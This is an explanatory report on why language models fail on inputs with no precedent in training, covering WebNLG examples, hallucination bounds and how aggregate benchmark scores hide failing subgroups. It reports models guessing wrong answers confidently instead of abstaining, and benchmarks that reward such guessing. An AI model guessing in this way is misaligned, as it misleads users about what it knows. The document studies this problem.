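# How language models fail on inputs with no precedent in their training data, and why average benchmark scores hide these failures

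## What it means for an input to have no precedent

A language model is a computer program that learns from a body of text and then produces text. The body of text is finite, so someone will eventually give the model a word, subject or task that was not in it. The model sometimes handles these inputs well, but sometimes it produces a well-formed sentence unrelated to what the person asked.

*The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) contains a small example of the second outcome. The organisers asked research teams to build systems that turn facts from a database into English. Each fact was a triple made up of a thing, a property and a value, such as Antwerp International Airport, operating organisation, Flemish Government. The training examples came from ten categories, including airports, astronauts and sports teams, but not athletes. The organisers also trained a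 simple neural network as a baseline for comparison with the teams' systems. Given the Antwerp triple, the baseline correctly named the Flemish government as the airport's operator. Given a triple linking the footballer Alessio Romagnoli to his youth club, A.S. Roma, it wrote "the administrative government is governed by the flemish government", the same sentence it wrote about a car, the Alfa Romeo 164.

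The organisers also had people rate the outputs, as described in a separate report, *WebNLG Challenge*. All three raters gave the Romagnoli sentence the lowest mark for meaning, but two gave it full marks for fluency and grammar. Current models are trained on a great deal of text about football and would not get Romagnoli wrong, but newer models still fail in this way on other inputs. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call such failures silent, because the model gives a fluent wrong answer when it could have declined to answer, and they consider them the central risk of deploying large models.

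### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, characters or bytes. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. The 2017 baseline had 1,300 tokens for reading triples and 5,013 for writing English, after the organisers replaced many names with placeholders such as COUNTRY. Many older systems mapped every word outside their vocabulary to a single unknown token (UNK), whereas today's large models have vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, mostly pieces of words.

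The training data is the text from which the model learns. At each position in that text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. The training procedure then looks at the token that actually follows and computes a penalty,

−log p(actual next token | preceding text),

which is close to zero if the model gave that token a probability near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Over many repetitions the procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the average penalty falls. The baseline learned in the same way, except that its predictions depended on the input triples as well as on the words already written.

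To generate text, the model again computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, then appends it to the text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probabilities add up to one whatever the input is. No outcome is reserved for "nothing like this was in training", and a model will write "I don't know" only if its training made those words likely. The model therefore still continues an unfamiliar input, and it has to draw on patterns in its training data to do so. This probably explains why the Flemish government appeared in a sentence about an Italian footballer.

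### Four kinds of novelty

Inputs can be new in quite different ways, and a model that handles one of them may fail on another.

The simplest case is a new word or name in a familiar setting, such as an airport that the training data never mentions. A model trained on text about other airports can produce the right sort of sentence and only has to get the name right. The 2020 edition of the WebNLG test separates this case from the harder one of a new category. According to *Towards Computationally Verifiable Semantic Grounding for Language Models* (2022), 28% of its English test items had familiar names and categories, 22% had new names and 50% had new categories.

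A new theme, or domain, tends to bring new names and new properties. In the half of the 2017 test that covered unseen categories, Gardent and colleagues counted 238 distinct subjects, of which 232 had never appeared in the training or development data. Of the 159 properties, 108 were new. The other 51 were familiar because categories share properties; singers have birthplaces, for example, just as astronauts do. Familiar properties do not always help a model. In *Neural data-to-text generation*, Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019) gave several systems four triples about the singer Ace Wilder, two of them with properties known from training (birthplace and occupation). One network, which generated text directly from the triples, produced "Test pilot Elliot See was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis." See was an astronaut, and astronauts were a training category.

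An input can also be new because it combines familiar parts in a new way. For example, a model might have seen one text about an airport's runway and another about its operator, and then have to put both facts into one sentence. *SPOR* (2024) tests this using the 2,179 WebNLG test items whose triples all occur in the training set. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) call handling such inputs compositional generalisation in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers. Much of the interest in it comes from a comparison with people, who easily understand new concepts by recombining ones they know.

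Finally, the rule or task can be new. Suppose someone makes up a card game, types in the rules and asks a language model for a legal move. The words and theme are ordinary, but no earlier text shows how to play this game.

Zero-shot tasks are easily confused with new tasks, but "zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no solved examples. The training data may still contain similar examples. In a zero-shot test from *GLM-130B* (2022), two large models received a few facts about the footballer Aleksandr Prudnikov, followed by the instruction "Verbalize". GLM-130B, a model for Chinese and English, stated his height and club correctly but left out the stadium. OpenAI's GPT-3 called him a midfielder, although the input contained no playing position. Both models may well have seen thousands of descriptions of footballers in training, perhaps including Prudnikov.

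Real inputs often combine several kinds of novelty. Wang and colleagues give the example of a clinician who asks about a new drug in a new patient population. The question's facts and domain are unfamiliar to the model, and its format may be too. If the model answers wrongly, the error alone does not show which kind of novelty caused it.

### Rare, absent and out-of-distribution

An item that occurs three times in the training data is rare, but it is not unseen. Training can adjust the model to an item each time it occurs. If an item never occurs, the model's response to it must depend on its resemblance to other things. Shimorina and Gardent (2018), in *Handling Rare Items in Data-to-Text Generation*, found that rare items strongly affected the performance of text generators, and that copying, which carries words directly from the input to the output, underperformed on both rare and unseen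 items. The same method can therefore do poorly on both, but evidence about rare items does not establish what happens with unseen ones.

Whether an input has a precedent also depends on what is being compared. Most long sentences have never been written before, so nearly every long prompt is new as an exact string, yet models handle most of them well. Calling an input unprecedented is informative only if one specifies whether the training data lacked the word, the theme, the combination of parts or the rule.

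A familiar question can require an answer that is not in the training data. Many people have asked who won last night's match, but no text from before the match contains the answer. Similarly, thousands of documents may state an open problem in mathematics without any of them containing a proof. Conversely, a question with a typing error in every word may be a new string even though its answer is in standard encyclopedias.

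The research literature more often uses the looser term "out-of-distribution." An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source or mix of inputs than the training data, so it need not be wholly new. Wang and colleagues offer a definition for models that train in several stages: an input x is out-of-distribution for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if its probability p_k(x) is below a chosen threshold τ_k. The stages usually include pretraining on a huge general collection of text, fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, and further training on data such as human preferences. A programming request in an odd format may be likely under the pretraining data but unlikely under the fine-tuning data. If the model failed on that request, the problem would be in following instructions, and more programming knowledge would not fix it.

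Whether a category is "unseen" depends on the pretraining data as well as the fine-tuning data. The 2017 baseline was trained from scratch, so a category missing from its training data was entirely unseen. *Towards Computationally Verifiable Semantic Grounding for Language Models* fine-tunes a pretrained model on WebNLG, so a category missing from the fine-tuning data could still have appeared often in the pretraining text.

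### How researchers establish that something was absent

The WebNLG organisers could count the properties absent from the training data because they had assembled that data themselves. For most large models, nobody outside the developer can do that. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) examined 30 models and found nine for which the public could learn how much of the test material was also in the training data. The developers of four had released the training data under open licences, and those of the other five had published overlap statistics and their method for computing them. For the remaining models, the public could only trust or guess that a test input was new. Hupkes and colleagues classify such cases as "assumed" shifts, in which researchers take the difference between training and test data for granted.

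Even when the training data is public, it can be hard to tell whether an input has a precedent. Pretraining datasets can contain trillions of tokens, far more than anyone could read, so researchers have to search them by machine. A search for an exact phrase will miss a paraphrase, a translation or a worked example of the same idea with different numbers. Researchers can therefore prove that a precedent exists by finding a match, but a failed search doesn't prove that there is none.

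Researchers have four main ways around this, and they do not license the same conclusions.

Researchers can withhold material from a model's training data to test how it handles inputs with no precedent. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) wanted to study typing errors as an out-of-distribution input, but noted that such inputs are hard to define for a model with massive pretraining. They therefore trained a small model, with 25 million parameters, on machine-written children's stories that they expected to be free of typos. Because the experimenter controls the training data, this method can show that the missing material caused a failure. But the models are usually small, and a large one might behave differently.

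Researchers can search the training text of a model built by someone else, or count how often something appears in it, if the developer has released the data. This gives evidence about models closer to the ones people use. It is weaker evidence about causes, because things people seldom write about may also be inherently harder.

A third way to identify inputs with no precedent is to use events that happened after a model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains no text. The training data cannot have described these events. Wang and colleagues argue that adjusting a model's parameters cannot supply facts about them unless the adjustment uses data that contains those facts, though a model with a search tool can look them up. However, most questions about recent events are familiar kinds of question with new answers, and some events are predictable, so a correct answer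 might be a good guess.

Researchers can also invent an input, such as a made-up word, a fictional person, or a puzzle with new rules. This is the most direct way to pose a new task, and it works even when a model's training data is secret. However, a puzzle that its author considers original may be a known one in a different form, and once the author publishes it, later models may train on it.

A result from a small model trained on controlled data and a result from a commercial model tested on an invented puzzle can both be sound and still bear on different questions. This report therefore groups the evidence by method. It starts with theory, then covers the inspection of vocabularies and test sets with unseen categories, before turning to experiments that withhold training material.

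### Benchmarks and aggregate scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with an agreed scoring method, used to compare systems. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. An aggregate score summarises the results on the whole set in a single number. For MMLU this is usually accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Suresh and colleagues measured 66.7% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Two models could both get that score while missing different questions, with one making errors across all subjects and the other failing nearly every question in a few.

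A benchmark's choice of test inputs matters as much as its scoring method. For decades, as Hupkes and colleagues recount, developers usually shuffled their examples and divided them at random into a training part and a test part. The two parts therefore resemble each other, and inputs without precedent enter the test only by accident and in small numbers. Scores on such tests rose quickly. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from 2018, they went from between 60 and 70 to above 90 in less than a year. Meanwhile, other studies kept finding failures in models with top scores on random splits. In 2017, the WebNLG organisers instead drew about half of their test from the five unseen categories and published separate scores for the seen half, the unseen half and the whole test.

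## What theory says about inputs a model has never seen

An accuracy score is an estimate, and how much it guarantees depends on where the test items came from. Suppose testers draw n items independently from some source, such as the questions people send to a chatbot. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, implies that with at least 95% probability the measured accuracy is within √(ln 40 / 2n) of the model's true accuracy on that source. For 1,000 items, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points.

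The guarantee covers only that source. If the source never produces a certain kind of question, the model could get every such question wrong without changing its expected score. More test items from the source would narrow the margin, but they still wouldn't test those questions. A team that tested its WebNLG system only on the ten training categories could not have learned from the score how the system would do on athletes.

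To go further, theorists have to assume something about how unseen inputs relate to seen ones. The results below differ mainly in what they assume.

### Estimating how often something new will turn up

Even if new inputs come from the same source as the training data, some will be unseen, because a finite sample does not contain everything the source can produce. The missing mass is the probability that the next item is one the sample lacks. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate it from the number of items that occur exactly once in the sample.

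If we draw one word at random from a sample of n words and treat it as if it had just arrived, it is new relative to the other n − 1 words exactly when it occurs once in the sample. If N₁ words occur once, the chance of drawing one of them is N₁/n, which is the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next word will be new.

The algebra confirms it. A word w with probability p_w occurs exactly once in n independent draws with probability n·p_w(1 − p_w)^(n−1). Adding this up over all words and dividing by n gives

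E[N₁]/n = Σ p_w(1 − p_w)^(n−1).

Each term on the right is the chance that w is missing from n − 1 draws and then appears on the next draw, so the sum is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. One more draw lowers this expected mass by at most 1/n, which is negligible for a large sample.

If 120 words in a 1,000-word corpus occur exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next word is new is 120/1,000, or 12%. The estimate doesn't depend on how many distinct words fill the other 880 positions. Because new words are a small share of the total, an average over all words can easily hide how a model handles them.

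*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses a guarantee that, for any source, the estimate from a sample of n words is within 3√(ln(4/δ)/n) of the true missing mass with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this worst-case margin is nearly 20 percentage points for 1,000 words, which is too loose to be much use, but only 0.6 points for a million.

The estimate also depends on independent draws, but words in real text come in clumps. An article about cricket uses "wicket" many times, and the next article may be about something else. Good-Turing also estimates only the total probability of new items, not which items they will be or whether a model would handle them correctly.

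### When the new inputs come from somewhere else

A new theme often means a new source, and then the missing mass of the old one is no guide. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied a classifier that learns in one domain, the source, and then has to work in another, the target. A spam filter trained on one company's email and installed at another would be an example. For a classifier h that answers yes or no, their bound is

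ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_T(h) is the error rate on the target, which is unknown, and ε_S(h) is the error rate on the source, which can be measured. The middle term, ½d(S, T), measures how different the two domains are for this kind of classifier. Any two classifiers that the learning method could have produced may disagree more often on one domain's inputs than on the other's, and ½d(S, T) is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single available classifier achieves. It is large when the same input has different correct answers in the two domains.

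To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d(S, T) higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding up these error rates gives the bound. If the source error were 5%, ½d(S, T) were 10 percentage points and λ were 3%, the target error could be at most 18%.

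We can rarely put useful numbers into this formula for a language model. Large networks can represent so many functions that, if source and target inputs are easy to tell apart, some pair probably agrees on almost every source input and disagrees on almost every target input. The gap is then close to 1, and the bound permits any error rate. Computing λ requires correct answers from the target domain, which are not available for a new domain. Outsiders also cannot sample the training data of most commercial models. Finally, the bound covers yes-or-no answers, not the text that a language model writes.

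The bound is still useful for thinking about what can go wrong. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had earlier argued in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* that a good choice of features is crucial for moving between domains. The placeholders in the WebNLG baseline are a simple example of such a choice. Replacing every country's name with COUNTRY makes texts about airports and texts about athletes look more alike, so the middle term shrinks. But if a placeholder hides information that the correct sentence depends on, λ grows.

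### Facts that occur only once

Kalai and Vempala connected the Good-Turing estimate to hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. They distinguish arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts, from systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from a rule. One of their examples of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Such a fact might appear in only one post.

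Their setting deliberately favours the model. The training documents are independent draws from a fixed source, each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and all of these facts are true. There is no prompt to mislead the model. They also assume that false statements of the same kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They call this last assumption regularity.

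The result applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if, for all the statements it generates with a given probability, the source produces them with that same probability on average.

Now suppose that facts seen once make up 20% of the training sample. By Good-Turing, about 20% of what the source produces next will be facts that the model has not seen. A calibrated model must then put about 20% of its own probability on unseen statements. Nothing in its training data separates the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false. So nearly 20% of what it generates will be false. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

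hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, a million falsehoods for every fact and perfect calibration, a 20% share gives a hallucination rate of at least 19.3%.

A program that only repeats its training text never hallucinates. This is consistent with the bound because the program puts no probability on unseen statements, which makes it miscalibrated by about 20%. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the share of facts that appear only once in its training data, so the bound can't be much higher.

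*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that minimising the training penalty tends to make a model calibrated. If a model were miscalibrated in the paper's sense, scaling a group of its probabilities up or down would lower its average penalty, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. The paper also cites OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

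The argument does not cover every model error. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate systematic facts, or facts that tend to appear many times in the training data. They suspect that invented references have other causes, such as limited model capacity, because most published articles appear on several web pages.

### Answering "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that respond to questions and are able to abstain. In their setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. A question is a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

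error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18%. This assumes that people ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when they do not.

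The bound concerns base models, which have only been pretrained. It does not make hallucination inevitable in general. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could use them where they apply, respond "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. Its output would match ordinary text very poorly, so its δ would be large.

Many finished models nevertheless guess. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers partly blame benchmarks for such guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both an error and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A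 developer who trains for high scores will therefore tend to train for guessing. The version in *Nature* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the deduction is nine points. If a model is 80% confident, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so the model should abstain.

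### Tests of the argument and replies to it

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on models small enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which choose each item from the one before it, on film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate rose only about half as much as the share of facts seen once, which is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and miscalibration also rose.

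They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. In T5-small, a Google model that they fine-tuned on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. Calibration therefore seems to matter, but these results don't provide a general method for reducing hallucinations.

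Most of the theoretical replies concern regularity, the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that if at most K statements are true, regularity makes each of the |U| unseen statements true with probability at most K/|U|, which is tiny. So a model that ever generates an unseen statement almost certainly generates false ones too, whether or not it is calibrated and however much training data it has. They also point out that a "fact" in this framework is only a statement that the source could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it said anything that Wikipedia does not contain, even if it was true.

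*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) observes that regularity leaves essentially no room for discovery, yet in July 2026 a mathematician working with Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem. The paper replaces regularity with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. If each has a probability between α and β of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods on the frontier is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). At α = β = ½, a model makes on average one false statement there for every discovery.

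Uzunoglu and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a material that had entered a public database after the training snapshot. Both models made more discoveries as the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once increased. They also tested one model on withheld materials from the same snapshot as the training data, and its false proposals increased with that share too. When they trained that model on the same data three or five times, the share was no longer linked to discoveries. The share was also based on combinations of elements, which are broader than single facts because one combination can form several materials. Chemistry has regularities that a model can apply across compounds, unlike most arbitrary facts, such as lunch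 orders. The experiment is therefore evidence about partly systematic facts and does not refute the original argument about arbitrary ones.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) give a more optimistic result in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes. Earlier work on computability had proved that, for some choices of correct answers, every possible language model fails on infinitely many inputs. The two results are compatible because infinitely many inputs can still have a tiny total probability. For instance, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million characters, but people rarely ask them.

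This does not refute Kalai and Vempala, because Suzuki and colleagues do not address their setting. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the structure of language or of the correct answers, so the answer to an unseen question can't be inferred from the answers to seen ones. Their guarantee therefore requires training data that covers nearly everything people are likely to ask. Such coverage makes unseen questions rare but does not improve the model's answers to them.

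### Does being outside the data predict failure?

Another definition of "unseen" is geometric. An example made up of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. The convex hull of the training set is the smallest convex region that contains all its points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when it predicts for a new point inside the hull and extrapolates when the point is outside. Many people have supposed that models do well because they interpolate, which would suggest that they fail when they extrapolate.

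Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. A rough calculation shows why. A point in the hull must at least lie between the smallest and largest training values on every coordinate. With 1,000 training points, a new point's value on any one coordinate is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001, so it falls within the training range with probability 1 − 2/1,001. If there are 5,000 independent coordinates, the probability that it falls within the range on all of them is (1 − 2/1,001)^5,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The hull is much smaller than the box formed by these ranges, so the probability of falling inside the hull is lower still.

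A model may have to extrapolate even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, as an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also points out. A model that gets 95% on an ordinary random test split may therefore be extrapolating on practically every item. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the usual distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is a doubtful indicator of how well a model generalises.

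*Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation even with 64 features, so new points can fall outside the hull even in the smaller set of features a model extracts. It also describes the extent of the extrapolation as limited, so how far outside a point lies may be more informative than whether it is outside.

Language models turn each token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the same reasoning should apply to prompts. Nearly every long prompt is also new as an exact string. A model's success on a new prompt depends on whether the pattern it has learned still holds for that prompt. Someone who has measured how far a spring stretches under weights of up to one kilogram has no data for 1.1 kilograms or for 50. They can safely predict the stretch at 1.1 kilograms, but at 50 kilograms the spring will probably break.

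### What only experiments can settle

Theory predicts that greater skill will not help a model with an arbitrary fact it has never seen, such as an obscure person's birthday, so the model should abstain or look the date up. A systematic fact, such as the sum of two long numbers, follows from a rule, so a model can get it right without having seen it before. But a particular model may not have learned the rule, or may be unable to apply it.

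Kalai and colleagues give an example with a very simple rule, counting letters. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. The task is difficult partly because these models receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens. No bound in this section predicts that one model would fail and the other succeed.

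Many inputs without precedent fall between the examples of the birthday and the sum. When the WebNLG baseline had to describe Alessio Romagnoli, the input included the name of his youth club, so the baseline didn't have to guess it. It needed to have learned, from airports and astronauts, a method of putting facts into sentences that also worked for footballers. Researchers can find out whether a system has learned such a method only by testing it on footballers.

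## How an average can stay high while a group of inputs fails

Suppose a test has 950 questions on familiar subjects and 50 on a new one. A model that gets all the familiar questions right and all the others wrong scores 95%. Only separate scores for the two groups would reveal the failure.

A subset of test inputs that share a stated property, such as a new subject, is a stratum. Many papers use the words "slice" or "subgroup" instead. If stratum k makes up a share w_k of the test and the model's accuracy on it is a_k, the aggregate accuracy is

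A = Σ w_k a_k.

The shares add up to one, so A is a weighted average, and a small stratum has little influence on it.

### The lowest accuracy a stratum can have

Take one stratum with share w and accuracy a, and let r be the accuracy on the rest of the test. Then A = wa + (1 − w)r. Since r cannot exceed 1, A is at most wa + (1 − w). Rearranging this, and remembering that accuracy cannot be negative, gives

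a ≥ max(0, (A − (1 − w))/w).

A model that scores 95% overall can fail every question in a group that makes up 5% of the test. It must score at least 50% on a group that makes up 10% of the test, and at least 75% on one that makes up 20%. In general, the error rate on a group is at most the overall error rate divided by the group's share of the test. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.7% on MMLU, so it could have failed every question in a group that made up a third of the test.

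The same arithmetic applies to changes between two versions of a model. If accuracy on a group that makes up 5% of the test inputs falls from 80% to zero, the overall score drops by only 4 points. A gain of 4.2 points on all the other inputs offsets that drop and leaves the overall score about the same.

The bound gives the worst case compatible with a score, and a stratum's true accuracy may be much higher. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) developed a less pessimistic version in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. The tester chooses which attributes can define a group, such as prompt length, and a minimum group size α. The method then estimates the average loss over the fraction α of inputs whose attributes predict the highest loss. If the attributes include the input itself and its correct answer, the worst group contains all the errors, and the result is the bound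 above. A group defined by prompt length cannot isolate errors as precisely, so its worst case is milder.

Whether a breakdown of errors reveals a failing group depends on which attributes define the groups. For example, the errors of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, varied significantly between groups defined by age and race together, but separate breakdowns by age and by race did not show this variation.

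### Repeated questions in a 2020 study

*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) is a well-known example. The systems it tested are long obsolete, but the breakdown of their results clearly shows failures that the overall scores hid.

One of the three datasets was Natural Questions, which pairs questions that people typed into a search engine with short answers from Wikipedia. The version used has 79,168 training questions and 3,610 test questions, divided at random. No test question is an exact copy of a training question, but an automatic comparison showed that 63.6% of the test questions had an answer that also occurred in the training set.

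Finding repeated questions took human judgement, because a repeat may use different words. Three experts compared each of 1,000 randomly chosen test questions with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers, and found a repeat for 32.5%. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" repeated the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie". The test therefore had three groups: repeated questions (32.5%), new questions with a repeated answer (63.6 − 32.5 = 31.1%), and questions whose answer was also new (36.4%).

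BART, a language model from Facebook that answered without consulting any documents, scored 26.5% overall. It got 67.6% of the repeated questions right, 10.2% of those with only a repeated answer, and 0.8% of the rest. Weighting these scores by the shares gives

0.325 × 67.6 + 0.311 × 10.2 + 0.364 × 0.8 = 21.97 + 3.17 + 0.29 = 25.43.

Repeated questions thus supply about 86% of the rebuilt total.

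The rebuilt total is 1.1 points below the published one because the published score covers all 3,610 questions, while the rebuilt total uses a share of repeated questions estimated from the sample of 1,000. If repeats made up 34.5% of the full test, and the middle stratum were correspondingly smaller, the rebuilt total would be 26.6%. An error of two points in the share is ordinary for a sample of that size.

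Lewis and colleagues also tried a program that found the most similar training question and returned its answer. This nearest-neighbour lookup could only return answers from the training set, so it scored zero on the third stratum. It still scored 26.7% overall, slightly more than BART.

Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which retrieved 100 documents from Wikipedia before answering, scored 51.4% overall and 34.5% on questions with new answers. It beat BART by 3.7 points on repeated questions and by 33.7 points on those with new answers. T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters and no access to documents, had the highest score on repeated questions, 77.2%, but scored 9.4% on questions with new answers.

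"New" here means absent from the question-and-answer training set. BART's pretraining text may well have contained some of the answers, and FiD could read them in the documents it retrieved. Lewis and colleagues also point out that common answers, such as countries, are less likely to end up in the third stratum. Part of the drop may therefore come from unusual answers, in addition to the lack of a precedent.

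### Micro-average, macro-average and worst stratum

The usual overall score is a micro-average, in which every test item counts equally. A macro-average takes the mean of the stratum scores, so every stratum counts equally. A third option is to report the lowest stratum score. The table compares the three for the Natural Questions systems and for the imaginary model from the start of this section.

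| System | Micro-average (%) | Macro-average (%) | Worst stratum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 26.5 | 26.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 26.7 | 25.5 | 0.0 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 36.3 | 9.4 |
| FiD | 51.4 | 51.4 | 34.5 |
| Imaginary model (950 familiar questions, 50 new) | 95.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

The macro-average clearly shows a problem with the imaginary model, but it adds almost nothing for the real systems because the three strata are nearly the same size. A macro-average corrects for unequal shares, but a high score on one stratum can still offset a low score on another.

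An average that weights every stratum equally depends on how the evaluator divides the inputs. Splitting football into ten leagues while leaving medicine whole would give football ten times the weight of medicine. Using the worst stratum's score prevents high scores from offsetting low ones, but it ignores improvements in the other strata, and with many small strata the lowest score may be low by chance.

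The data behind *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, records 363 benchmarks that give scores for subsets of the task and 91 that do not. To reveal a failing group, the subsets have to match the suspected cause of failure. A breakdown by difficulty or topic, for example, would not have separated the repeated questions in Natural Questions from the new ones.

### Tests with too few new inputs

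The shares w_k describe the test, but users may send a model a very different mix of questions. If their requests have shares u_k, the accuracy they experience is Σ u_k a_k. If only 10% of their questions repeat a training question, 20% have a repeated answer, and 70% need a new answer, BART's accuracy would be 9.4%, down from the rebuilt 25.4%, and FiD's would be 40.9%, down from 50.8%. The change in mix alone would reduce BART's score by nearly two-thirds and FiD's by about a fifth.

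*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) cites earlier results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, in which a model scored 54% overall but between 27% and 74% on individual topics. A test designer could move that model's overall score to any value in that range by changing the mix of topics.

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) tested how much such choices affect 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 models. It grouped questions on which a model's predictions were similar, then removed questions that closely resembled others, which reduced the weight of over-represented groups. Accuracy often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, but stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

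They propose publishing a second number, Harmony, next to the average. It gives each of K groups a weight

p_k ∝ w_k exp(−((a_k − A)/b)²),

where b is a scale based on the spread of the group scores. Large groups and groups near the average get more weight. Harmony is −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln K, which is 1 when the weights are all equal and approaches 0 when one group has nearly all the weight.

Harmony can be high when groups perform very differently and low when they perform the same. Two groups of equal size with accuracies of 100% and 0% are equally far from their average, so the formula gives them the maximum Harmony of 1. Two groups with identical accuracies that make up 90% and 10% of the inputs get only 0.47, although the average equals the accuracy of both. Harmony may be useful for screening many benchmarks quickly, but it can't replace each group's score.

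### Gains and losses that cancel

A stable average can also hide individual answers that change in opposite directions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of meaningless made-up words in front of ordinary benchmark questions. The questions were of a familiar kind, but the strings had no precedent and contained no information about the answers, so an ideal model would have ignored them.

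Each question was answered 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different strings of about 10,000 tokens. The difference between the two accuracies is the question's change, Δ_i, and the mean of Δ_i is the change in the benchmark score. The study also computed the mean of |Δ_i|, which it calls instability, and the average drop among the worst-affected tenth of questions.

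OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 78.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the extra text changed this average by 0.0 points. But its instability was 4.3 points, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 19.7 points. GPT-5.5 was steadier, with instability of 2.4 points and a 10.0-point drop in accuracy on the worst-affected tenth, while its average rose by 0.3 points.

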